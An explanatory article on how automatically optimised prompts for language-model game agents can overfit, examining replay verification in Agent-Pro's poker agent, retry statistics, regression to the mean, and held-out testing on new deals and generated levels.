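# Overfitting in language-model game agents with optimised prompts, and how held-out games test for it

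## Prompts as game strategies, and what it means for one to overfit

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it can play poker when given a written description of a hand and a request for a move. People who build game agents this way often leave the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged and work on the prompt, the text the model receives before each decision. A prompt for a card game may contain the rules, the legal moves, advice on when to fold and notes on the other players. Changing the advice changes how the model plays. Automatic methods can now write the advice from records of finished games, and some of them raise scores a great deal. The advice overfits when it raises the score in the games it came from but helps little, or does harm, in others.

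### A fixed model and its prompt as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed. For a language-model agent, that rule is the fixed model together with its prompt. *Agent-Pro* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) took this view of an agent for Blackjack and Texas Hold'em, so learning a policy meant searching for better instructions.

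Code around the model turns the state of the game into text, passes that text to the model along with the prompt, and translates the reply into a legal move. Often it also keeps a memory of earlier play. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing agents by how they build these parts. Everything around the model, including the prompt, is usually called the harness.

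Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tried three similar openings on a test of school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two gave 49.4%. In games, the wording affects a whole sequence of moves. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, report that slight variations in the prompt produce different effective policies and can reverse the ranking of two models. This sensitivity makes prompts worth optimising, but it also means that an optimiser can find, by chance, wordings that score well for reasons that would not hold elsewhere.

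### The optimisation loop

In 2022 Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, treated the instruction as a program, had one language model propose candidates and kept the one that scored best. A year later Yang and colleagues showed the model its own past prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Both groups worked mainly on fixed sets of questions, and researchers extended the approach to games soon after.

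*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop in its simplest form to a game agent. The games come from BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only its surroundings and receives a mission, such as putting a purple box next to a yellow key.

1. Play. The agent plays 20 games on freshly generated maps with its current prompt.
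2. Reflect. A language model reads the records of six of those games and lists faults in order of severity, each with the part of the prompt it blames and a suggested change.
3. Rewrite. A further call to the model edits the prompt to deal with the first fault on the list.
4. Score. The agent plays again with the edited prompt.
5. Keep or discard. The edit survives if the average score beats the old one by a set margin, first on the maps of this cycle and then on a second set of 20 maps that stays the same throughout. Otherwise the program drops the edit and tries the next fault.

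After 20 such cycles, the model's weights are unchanged. In one configuration, success on the hardest task, fetching one object and putting it next to another, rose from 8.3% to 72.5% on maps not used in the optimisation.

Other systems differ in the details. Xie and colleagues keep eight competing prompts and store lessons in a memory that persists when a prompt is replaced. Zhang and colleagues first test a rewrite by replaying the game that led to it. But every system decides what to keep based on scores from a finite number of games, so it can overfit to those games.

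### Scenarios and the three sets of them

A scenario is one fully specified game. Scenarios can differ in the deal or map, the starting position, the agent's seat (moving first is an advantage in many games), the opponents and the rules. A computer usually generates the deal or map from a single number, the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "context" for whatever picks out one instance of a game in this way.

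Even with all of this fixed, the same prompt in the same scenario can lead to different moves, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Fernandes and colleagues ran one unchanged prompt through the same 20 maps of their door-opening task six times, altering only the seed of the model's sampling, and its success rate ranged from 30% to 65%. An optimiser that scored this prompt at 30% and then at 65% would record a gain of 35 percentage points, although the prompt had not changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found differences between identical runs even with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero.

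Three sets of scenarios keep the steps of the loop apart. The training set supplies the games from which the model writes instructions. The development set, also called the validation set, serves to choose between candidate prompts. The held-out test set does neither job, and researchers score it only when the prompt is final. In the BabyAI experiment the fresh maps of each cycle form the training set and the 20 unchanging maps form the development set. A further 20 maps, each played with six sampling seeds that the optimiser never used, form the test set. (Fernandes and colleagues call the second set "held-out" as well. Since it decides which edits survive, it is a development set in the terms used here.)

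### True value, measured score and the gap between them

Let D be the distribution of scenarios that the agent is meant to handle, for example all shuffles of a deck against a given group of opponents. Write R(π, s) for the average score of policy π in scenario s, taken over the model's random sampling. The true value of the policy is the average over the whole distribution:

V(π) = E[R(π, s)], with s drawn from D.

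Nobody can play every shuffle. What an experimenter has is a sample S of n scenarios and the scores r₁ to rₙ that the agent happened to get in them:

M(π, S) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

If S is a random sample from D and had no influence on the policy, M is an unbiased estimate of V. If the agent plays each of the n scenarios k times, the variance of M is B/n + W/(nk), where B measures how much R varies between scenarios and W measures how much results vary between plays of the same scenario. More replays shrink only the second term. A thousand replays of ten deals give a precise estimate of performance on those deals, but the variance of the estimate for poker as a whole is still about B/10.

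When S did influence the policy, the estimate is no longer unbiased, however many games went into it. The generalisation gap measures the result. It is the score on scenarios used in optimisation minus the score on held-out ones:

gap(π) = M(π, S_train) − M(π, S_test).

A prompt overfits when optimisation raises M on the scenarios it uses by more than it raises V. In the worst case, V falls. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) explains that, with a large enough search and a fixed, finite set of tasks, an optimiser can find candidates that improve the measured score without improving performance anywhere else. This is partly due to selection bias, the overestimate that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores, and partly due to the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 pieces, and most of them can't be distinguished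 by their scores on a few dozen games.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives a small example from outside games, in which a model had to recognise hate speech. With a hand-written prompt, a single short question, the model misclassified between 17.5% and 20% of the training examples. With a longer prompt that an optimiser had tuned for accuracy, it misclassified 8.7%. On test examples the error rates were 14.5% with the hand-written prompt and 14.1% with the optimised one, a difference well within chance, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was limited to the training examples.

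A gap between training and test scores need not ruin the choice of prompt. Yang and colleagues often found training accuracy 5% to 20% above test accuracy, and by default they used no validation set. When they did set one aside, its scores rose and fell with the training scores. If every candidate prompt overfits to about the same extent, the one with the highest training score is still the best, but that score is too high. A small gap also means little unless the held-out score is good, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a player who moves at random has a gap of zero.

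### Four reasons why a score can fall on new games

It is tempting to read any drop on new games as overfitting. The best-known warning against this comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had by then used for almost a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. They split a drop of this kind into three parts, which in the notation above (D′ and S′ being the new distribution and the new sample) are

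M(S) − M(S′) = [M(S) − V_D] + [V_D − V_D′] + [V_D′ − M(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old sample, the second is the change in distribution, and the third is sampling error on the new set. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. This is hard to explain by years of tuning to particular images, although many people expected the first bracket to be the largest. The new images were slightly harder, and when Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels.

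For game agents, it helps to divide the first two brackets again, giving four possible causes of a lower score on new games. The instructions may fit particular scenarios, such as by recommending a bluff that worked against one hand. The original measurement may have been lucky. The new games may differ in kind, so that sound advice no longer applies, as when a rule for exploiting timid players is used against bold ones. Or the new games may be harder, so that any policy would score lower. These causes can be distinguished in practice. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) traced a large gap to selecting prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge, even though nearly half of the winning prompt was a memorised answer key.

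Suppose that a poker agent starts with a plain prompt and ends with an optimised one, and that the experimenter compares the two prompts by having the agent play with each one in every setting.

| Games played | Starting prompt, win rate | Optimised prompt, win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training deals, score recorded during optimisation | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Training deals, replayed with new sampling seeds | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
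| New deals, same opponents | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New deals, new opponents | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

The prompt and the deals are the same in the first two rows, so the five points lost between them were luck. Only the deals change between the second and third rows. The starting prompt does as well on the new deals as on the old, so the new deals are no harder, and the optimised prompt loses seven points because some of its advice fitted particular deals. It loses another 14 points in the last row, where the opponents are new. The starting prompt, which was never adapted to any opponents, loses ten points there too, so ten of the 14 are due to stronger opponents. The other four are due to advice that worked against the old opponents but fails against the new ones. Without the starting prompt's scores for comparison, all 14 points would look like a failure to generalise.

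The subtraction is only approximate because it assumes that harder games lower every policy's score by the same number of points. The equivalent assumption failed for image models on CIFAR-10, the other benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, where the better models lost less accuracy. Small differences also take many games to detect. Distinguishing those last four points from zero would require more than 2,000 independent games in each of the four cells, though playing both prompts on the same deals can reduce that number.

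### Why games suit the question

Games make these comparisons easier than most other tasks do, because the rules determine who won and no human or model has to judge the result. Hu and colleagues describe game environments as controllable, reproducible and cost-effective. An experimenter can change the opponents while keeping the cards the same, or use stored seeds to recreate a past game. Xie and colleagues save the seeds together with the moves played so far, so that an agent can resume from a chosen point.

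An exact score can still vary from run to run. Each move becomes part of what both players see next, so a small early difference can send two runs of the same scenario in different directions. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that strategic play therefore needs more repetitions than question-answering tests, where about five already make the estimates considerably more stable.

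Generated games help with a different problem, which is that the model may have seen the test questions in training. Fernandes and colleagues note that a generator lowers this risk because it can produce a nearly endless supply of starting states. Kirk and colleagues describe the same arrangement in Procgen, a suite of video games in which agents train on 200 fixed levels and are then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. New seeds are easy to produce, but they change only what the generator was built to vary, so new opponents and new rules have to come from another source.

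## What replaying the same game can and cannot verify

With a stored seed, an experimenter can deal the same cards again and replay the game that led to a new instruction, this time with the instruction in the prompt. Accepting the instruction because the score goes up is called replay verification. Agent-Pro (2024) used it for poker, and Zhang and colleagues described the procedure in enough detail to follow.

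### How Agent-Pro wrote and checked its advice

In Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards, called hole cards. The dealer then turns up five community cards in three stages, first three together (the flop) and then two one at a time. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. Agent-Pro played against three opponents, two trained by reinforcement learning and one run by GPT-3.5. Before each move, the model wrote a "self-belief" about its own cards, plan and risks and a "world-belief" about the other players, then used both to make its next decision.

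After a loss, the model reviewed these beliefs rather than the individual moves. In poker the result comes only at the end, so the model cannot tell from a 20-chip loss which of a dozen decisions was wrong. Zhang and colleagues prompted it to consider whether its beliefs agreed with the outcome, whether its beliefs and actions contradicted each other, whether it had read its opponents' intentions correctly, and why it had lost. When they removed the beliefs and had the model reflect on the moves alone, it wrote vaguer and wordier advice.

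The model then turned its review into two kinds of instruction. A behavioural guideline contained a goal, a strategy and, if the game seemed typical, the game itself as an example for later use. World modelling covered easily overlooked rules and a description of each opponent's style. One resulting guideline was to avoid raising with a weak hand, wait for the flop, and fold if the flop did not help.

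Zhang and colleagues dealt 500 hands for training and kept the 167 in which the agent lost a large number of chips. The agent played one of these games with its latest prompt and reflected on it only if it lost again. It then added the new text to its prompt and replayed the game with the same opponents and initial conditions. If the final score was higher, the text stayed. If not, the model wrote another version, and after three failed retries the program discarded the game. Text that passed went on to a separate evaluation on other hands. Zhang and colleagues skipped the verification in Blackjack, which they considered simple enough to do without it.

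### Reflexion, where a successful retry is the goal

A year earlier, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let an agent retry tasks it had failed, including some in AlfWorld, a text game in which the agent moves around a house by typing commands. After a failed attempt, a model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, the game returned to its starting state, and the agent tried again with up to three of its latest reflections in the prompt. Over 12 rounds, it solved 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks. A control agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

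In one task the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then carried it to desk 2 and failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt.

That note is useless in any room where the lamp stands somewhere else. This is no objection to Reflexion, because the aim was to finish this task in this room, and remembering where the lamp is counts as a perfectly good way to do it. Agent-Pro took the same kind of event, a better second attempt, as grounds for carrying a text into later games, and for that purpose the location of the lamp is worth nothing. (Zhang and colleagues did include a baseline called Reflexion, but in their version the model only checked its answer once before each move, so the comparison says nothing about replays.)

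### From a higher score to a better policy

Anyone who accepts an instruction on the strength of a replay, and then uses it in other games, relies on an argument like this:

1. The replay kept the scenario fixed.
2. The score rose.
3. So the new instruction caused the rise.
4. So the instruction will also raise the score in other games.

Zhang and colleagues did not draw the last conclusion from the replay alone, and they did not report how often an unchanged prompt would have passed. The objections below that cite no source are therefore inferred from the design of the loop, and they use invented numbers where a calculation requires them.

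The first premise is true of the cards, the seats and the choice of opponents, but not of the agent's own sampling. Zhang and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1, at which a model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word. The example settings in their published code exclude only the least likely words, which make up about 5% of the total probability. GPT-3.5, playing at the same table, also chose its moves partly at random.

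The BabyAI runs in the previous section showed that an unchanged prompt can score very differently on the same scenarios. Because of this variation, an agent given extra attempts can succeed where it failed before. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one software-repair agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

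### How often would the score have risen anyway?

The direct way to test whether new advice helps is to let the agent try again without it. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with the tasks from *Reflexion*, using an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The agent failed 58 of the 134 household tasks on its first attempt. Given up to five more attempts, it solved 24 of the 58 without notes and 26 with its reflections in the prompt. It solved 15 tasks only with the reflections and 13 only without them.

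On a set of 100 questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia, plain retrying recovered 14 of 64 failures and finished one point ahead of reflection. But when Shinn and colleagues had earlier used questions from the same collection, none of their control agents went on to solve a question it had failed in the first round. The models differed, and the base rate probably did too. The chance of passing a replay without having learned anything therefore varies between systems, so experimenters have to measure it for each one.

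Reflection helps in many cases. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents optimisation problems. After a failure, they either started afresh or had the model diagnose the failed attempt first. Retries succeeded 39% of the time after a fresh start and 66% of the time after a diagnosis. Most of the advantage came from failures where the feedback identified the defect. When a judge had explained what was wrong with the method, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Success was far less common when the only feedback was that the result must improve. A poker score is feedback of this second kind, because it shows how many chips the agent lost but leaves the model to guess why.

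The 39% matters when interpreting a replay because, in that experiment, a rule that accepted any text followed by a success would have accepted a blank page about that often.

### Regression to the mean

Agent-Pro started its replays from losses, and this choice alone makes a rise in the score more likely. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by chance, and the chance part is unlikely to repeat. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces this effect, called regression to the mean, to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. Patients who use the most health care in one year also tend to use less in the next, as *Implementation Science Workshop* explains, so a programme that enrols them at their peak will appear to work even if it does nothing. Without a comparison group, an evaluator cannot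 tell whether the programme reduced their use of care or it would have fallen anyway.

In poker, for example, an agent's current prompt might lead it to fold early on a certain deal half of the time, losing 2 chips, and to stay in until the end the other half, losing 20. Its average loss on this deal is 11 chips. Heavy losses trigger reflection, so the recorded score is −20. If the agent replays the deal with the same prompt, it will still lose 11 chips on average, which looks like a gain of 9, and it will beat the recorded score half of the time.

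Replaying a deal keeps the variation between deals (B) fixed, so regression to the mean acts only on the variation between plays of the same deal (W). If the agent lost because an opponent held a better hand, the opponent will hold it again in the replay. The selection of 167 hands from 500 matters less than it seems, because some of the bad luck in those original losses disappears when the agent plays the hand again during training. But Agent-Pro reflected only if it lost this new play as well, and the replay had to beat that second loss.

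The size of this effect in Agent-Pro is unknown, but a simple case gives a rough idea. If scores never tied, and the recorded loss came from the worse half of the prompt's possible results on that deal, a replay with the same prompt would beat it three times in four on average. In real poker, the agent often folds at the same point twice and gets the same score. Because the rule required an improvement, these ties count against the new text.

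### Four attempts at the same test

A text that failed its replay did not end the matter, because the model could write three more. If a useless instruction has probability p of passing one replay, the probability that at least one of four useless instructions passes is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

If each replay has an even chance of beating the recorded score, as in the deal above, the chance that at least one text is accepted is 15/16, or 94%. It is 68% if the chance per replay is 25%, and still 34% if the chance is 10%. Even if every instruction in the series were harmful and cut the chance of beating the recorded score from one half to one third, at least one text would be accepted 80% of the time.

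This matters most when a hand is lost to bad cards despite good decisions. The right response is then to change nothing, but the loop could do that only after failing four times in a row.

To see how the retries affect the collection of accepted advice, suppose half of the training hands contain a real lesson. The model always finds it, and the text it writes has a 90% chance of passing a replay. The other half contain no lesson, so all the text written about them is useless.

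| Chance that useless text passes one replay | Accepted texts with a real lesson, one attempt allowed | Accepted texts with a real lesson, four attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 52% |
| 25% | 78% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% |

With no check at all, the share would be 50%. In the first row, then, four attempts cancel nearly everything that the replay contributes.

The experimenter can fix this by adding the comparison group that the medical example lacked. This means replaying the deal several times with the old prompt and several times with the new one, then comparing the averages. On the deal where the agent loses either 2 or 20 chips, ten replays of each prompt would give a difference with a standard error of about 4 chips, so a gain of nine would be fairly convincing. But testing one sentence of advice about one hand this way would take 20 games instead of one.

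### A sound lesson about one hand

Enough replays of one deal can settle whether an instruction causes a higher score on that deal. Even if it does so every time, the instruction may still be bad advice for other deals.

For example, an agent playing Texas Hold'em might be dealt a seven and a two of different suits, widely regarded as the worst starting hand, and correctly fold. The flop then brings two more sevens and a king, which would have given the agent three of a kind. After reading the record, the model writes the instruction "Call with 7-2". The replay uses the same deck order, so the same flop arrives, and the agent stays in and wins. The win does not come from sampling luck, so the instruction would also pass a hundred replays.

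The rule's value elsewhere depends on how often such a flop comes. With two cards in the agent's hand, 50 remain, and they form 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible flops. For two pair or better made with the hole cards, at least two of the three flop cards must be sevens or twos. Three sevens and three twos are left among the 50 cards, along with 44 others. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six useful cards and 44 ways to complete the flop, which makes 660, and another 20 flops consist entirely of sevens and twos. The total is 680 of 19,600, or about one flop in 29. (This excludes flops such as seven, king, king, where the pair of kings belongs to everybody.)

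If calling costs 2 chips and the agent folds whenever it misses, it has to win about 56 chips each time it hits to break even. The actual figure is somewhat lower because a single pair of sevens sometimes wins. The replay provides no information about any of this, because it samples only one of 19,600 possible flops, and the model wrote the instruction after seeing that flop.

Zhang and colleagues' case studies include a hand very like this one, although it illustrates play after learning rather than verification. The agent held a king and a two and called two rounds of raises. The flop brought an ace and two more kings, and the agent won 50 chips. A plain model with the same cards and opponents folded and lost 2. Calling may have been reasonable, but a flop with exactly two more kings comes about once in 139 deals, so the 52-chip difference is almost no evidence about the quality of the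 decision. In another case, the agent called with a five and a three of different suits, and the first four community cards included all three remaining threes, which happens about once in 4,900 deals.

Agent-Pro trained on hands it had lost heavily, so a folded 7-2, which loses few chips, would be rare among them. When the agent has lost heavily, almost any instruction that makes it fold sooner will improve its score on that deal. "Fold a pair of aces before the flop" would pass on every hand in which aces happened to lose, even though aces are the best starting hand. Zhang and colleagues observed that the version of Agent-Pro built on Llama 2 learned to fold at the start and lose only its first few chips, but they did not connect this with the verification. Selecting heavily lost hands favours instructions to fold, but it is unclear how much this shaped the final prompts, and on 20 hand-picked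 games the trained agent folded before the flop less often than an untrained model did.

Hidden information makes the problem worse. Agent-Pro's prompt for describing its opponents referred to the real hands shown at the end of the game, which no player knows while betting. Suppose that one opponent raised with a weak hand. The model may describe this player as a frequent bluffer, and the replay will seem to confirm it, because the player has the same weak hand and may well raise again. The agent has seen the opponent's cards, which can look like an understanding of how that opponent plays. Even after the replay, the description of the player's general style rests on a single observation.

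Phrasing the lesson broadly doesn't help either. "Call with 7-2", "Don't give up weak hands before the flop" and "Stay in against this table" all lead to the same call on this deal, so all three pass. The replay can't show which is better, although their effects on the next hundred deals would be very different. If the model also names the wrong cause, the text may contain no true lesson at all.

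Models often misdiagnose failures. *BenchTrace* (2026) tests how well models explain failures in 1,821 annotated episodes. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each passed less than 30% of its complete reflection tests, mainly because they misdiagnosed the failure. It also found that agents' reflections did not generalise beyond the original context and made the agents worse in other contexts. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to produce original answers under set constraints. Their second attempts, made after reflection, repeated the original type of error more often than chance would predict.

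*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery on the same task separately from improvement on later tasks. It tested five agent frameworks on long sequences of office work, conversation and research tasks. Retries succeeded on only a limited share of the failed tasks, and changes to what the agents stored did not necessarily improve their later work. On the fourth step, all three studies suggest that success on a second attempt is weak evidence about the next task, though none of them used card games.

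### The case for replay as a filter

Replaying the same deal still has an advantage over trying the new prompt on the next hand. In poker, much of the score depends on the cards, so a good instruction can look like a failure on a bad hand. Let B be the variance in scores between deals and W the variance when the same deal is replayed, and assume that both prompts vary equally. If each prompt plays a different random deal, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2(B + W). If they play the same deal, it is only 2W. With B at 400 and W at 100, these variances are 1,000 and 200, so one replayed pair gives as precise a comparison as five pairs of unrelated deals. The replayed pair measures the instruction's effect on that one deal, not its average effect over all deals, but that may be enough for a first check.

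Replaying the same game is a useful first check because the text a model writes about its own failures can make it perform worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models revised written instructions for 30 rounds with no information about whether the revisions worked. The share of tasks passed fell from 39.9% to 26.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 52.9% to 40.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. All 20 repeated evaluations showed the decline. Shinn and colleagues saw a similar effect on 50 hard programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. Adding reflection without running tests lowered this to 52%, running tests without reflection left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%.

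These experiments show that unchecked revision is risky, but not that a replay would be a good enough check. *Reflexion* gives a reason to be wary of weak checks. Its agent checked its Python programs with tests it had written itself. On one set of problems, about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the plain model's 80.1%. On another set, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 91%, compared with the plain model's 80.1%.

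Replaying a game filters out useless prompt text more reliably when the agent plays the same deal almost the same way every time, because it then seldom beats its old score by luck. The bottom row of the table above shows this case, where a single replay removes 90% of the useless text and loses 10% of the useful text. A replay also catches instructions that the agent ignores, that confuse it, or that break the format it must use to state its moves. Almost any deal can reveal these faults, and there is little reason to keep a text that fails four times in a row on the hand it was written for.

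Replaying several games at once can remove some of the overfitting. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains the model that writes the prompts, rewarding it for how well a new prompt scores on a repeat of the previous batch of tasks, with a safeguard against overfitting to the latest batch. In a batch of 20 poker hands, the rule "Call with 7-2" would gain on the one lucky flop and lose on most of the other hands where it applied. But if 7-2 came up only once in the batch, the rule would still pass, as it would in a replay of a single game.

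Zhang and colleagues wrote that verification reuses the training data and "can not ensure the generalizability of the new policy", so they then tested each accepted text on other hands. Replaying mainly helps by removing the luck of the deal, but new hands can do this too if two prompts play the same cards and neither has learned from those hands.

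## Testing on new deals and starting positions

An instruction that exploits one lucky deal should stop helping when the cards change, so testing on new deals is the simplest check for overfitting to particular deals. This check predates prompt optimisation. Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted it after finding that agents could master hundreds of levels of a video game and still play badly on levels they had not seen.

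### Generated levels in reinforcement learning

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching any obstacle. Each level is generated from its own seed. They trained agents for the same length of time on different numbers of levels, then scored them on levels none of them had seen. The better of their two main neural networks gave these results.

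| Levels in the training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels looks like the best of the six if you read only the middle column. Mazes required far more training levels than CoinRun. An agent trained on 16,000 random mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones.

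*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, which resembles replay verification, the agent played the same levels in the same order every time, moving on when it finished a level and starting again when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters shuffled the levels, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game generally.

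These agents learned by adjusting the weights of a neural network, which can store a lot about particular levels. A prompt of a page or two cannot hold the solutions to 4,000 levels, so prompt optimisation may need far fewer training scenarios. But a page can easily hold the peculiarities of three or four scenarios, and several of the experiments below trained on no more than that.

### How Agent-Pro divides its hands

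Zhang and colleagues used three separate sets of hands to develop and test Agent-Pro in Limit Texas Hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. The agent wrote its instructions from 167 training hands. After an instruction passed its replay, the program compared the new prompt with the old one on two hands drawn from a development set of 20. They then tested the final prompt on 100 new hands, dealing each in 16 versions, for a total of 1,600 games.

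The training hands were all heavy losses, but Zhang and colleagues sampled new hands for the test. The test therefore shows whether a prompt tuned only to limit losses on bad hands also improves results on ordinary ones.

The Blackjack experiment used 50 lost games for training and 900 new games for testing. It had no development set because the agent did not search among alternatives.

### Sixteen versions of each deal

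In poker, a weak player with good cards often beats a strong player with bad ones. Position matters too, since players who act later have seen what the others did. Zhang and colleagues controlled for both by having every player hold every hand and sit in every seat. With K opponents there are K + 1 players, so this takes (K + 1)² games, or 16 for a table of four.

For example, the list of hands for closer study includes one deal twice. The four hands are a pair of aces, queen-six, nine-two and five-four, and the community cards are a seven, a queen, a ten and two threes. The agent holds the aces in one version and the five-four in the other, where all the hands have moved one place round the table.

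If we number the players, hands and seats from 0 to 3, player p in version (i, j) receives hand p + i and sits in seat p + j, wrapping from 3 back to 0. As i and j each run from 0 to 3, the rotation gives every player each of the 16 combinations of hand and seat exactly once.

If all four players follow the same rule and never vary their moves, the result of a game depends only on which hand is in which seat. The 16 versions include four such arrangements, each repeated four times with the players moved round. Within one arrangement, every player sits in each seat once and so collects each seat's winnings once. These winnings add up to zero, because the chips one player wins are the chips the others lose. All four players therefore finish on exactly zero, however lopsided the deal. If a player finishes above zero, the reason must be a difference in how the four play.

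The result still depends partly on luck, because all 16 versions use the same community cards, and these can favour one style of play over another. Suppose the flop contains two more sevens to go with the seven and two from the previous section. An agent with the rule "Call with 7-2" holds that hand in four of the 16 versions and can win in all four, while an agent that folds it wins nothing in those versions. Both policies get the same cards, but the worse policy does better on this deal. Playing more deals is the only way to average this out.

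Some variation also remains because the models' own choices are partly random. Zhang and colleagues repeated each test five times and averaged the results, which reduces this variation but not the effect of which deals were chosen.

The 16 versions also don't cover all 24 × 24 = 576 ways to assign four hands and four seats to four players. If the hands and seats both rotate, the agent always has the same opponent on its left, and the same opponent holds the five-four whenever the agent holds the aces.

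### The margin over the strongest opponent

To compare prompts on the development hands, Zhang and colleagues used the agent's margin over its best opponent. With S_j for a player's score in version j, the formula is

Δ = 1/(K + 1)² × Σ_j [S_j(agent) − max_i S_j(opponent i)],

where j runs over the (K + 1)² versions and i over the K opponents.

The formula takes the maximum separately in each game, so it subtracts the score of whichever opponent did best in that game rather than that of the strongest opponent overall. This makes a large difference. Suppose four equally good players take turns winning, and in each game the winner gains 30 chips and the other three lose 10 each. The agent finishes 40 chips ahead of the highest-scoring opponent in a quarter of the games and 40 behind in the rest, so Δ is −20 even though the agent breaks even.

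A negative Δ is therefore normal, and the program only needs to check whether it rises. But Δ can rise even if the agent wins no more than before. If the agent played more cautiously and halved the stakes of every game, Δ would go from −20 to −10 while its average winnings stayed at zero. So the formula somewhat favours prompts that keep the pots small, but how much this influenced the choice of prompts is unknown. The bias does not distort the final results, because Zhang and colleagues reported them as each player's average number of chips.

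### What the agent gained from learning

The results come from models from 2024 and earlier, which today's models far surpass. They are therefore evidence about the learning method rather than about how well language models play poker. Two of the opponents were trained by reinforcement learning. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action, and DMC learns these values from the results of many complete games.

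Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Agent-Pro that writes down its beliefs but has no learned instructions, so readers can separate the effect of the beliefs from that of the instructions. The table gives the average chips won per game.

| Model | Plain | With beliefs | With beliefs and learning | Gain from beliefs | Further gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
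| GPT-3.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With GPT-4, the whole system won 2.9 more chips than the plain model, but only 1.6 of these came from adding learning to an agent that already wrote down its beliefs. An agent that learned without writing down its beliefs won 2.5 chips, 1.1 more than the plain model, so learning helped somewhat more when the agent did both. A human player who faced the same opponents won 5.7 chips.

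A simpler way to use past games is to paste them into the prompt. Adding three lost games raised plain GPT-4's winnings from 1.4 to 2.0 chips, while adding three won games lowered them to 0.9. The written instructions raised winnings more than the raw records did, at least with these few examples.

The tables of results have no standard errors, which would depend more on the number of deals than on the number of games. Suppose the difference between two prompts, averaged over the 16 versions of each deal, had a standard deviation of 5 chips across deals. With 100 deals, the standard error would be 0.5 chips, so the gain of 1.6 chips would be convincing, but the gain of 0.4 for Llama 2 could easily be chance.

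The result was different in blackjack, where GPT-4 won 40.4% of the 900 new games with learning and 40.6% without it. The plain model won 34.0%, so the beliefs account for the whole improvement. But GPT-4 did about as well, winning 40.9%, when the prompt only asked it to reason before acting. Learning added 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for Qwen-72B. If the games are independent, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so all three changes could easily be due to chance. Only Llama 2 clearly improved, from 8.0% to 23.1%.

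The results may differ between the games because there was less left to learn in Blackjack. Good play in Blackjack needs only a few rules about when to take another card, and GPT-4 had probably already learned them. The Blackjack agent also had no replay check and no search, so comparing the two games can't show whether those steps were responsible for the result in poker.

### What the poker test leaves open

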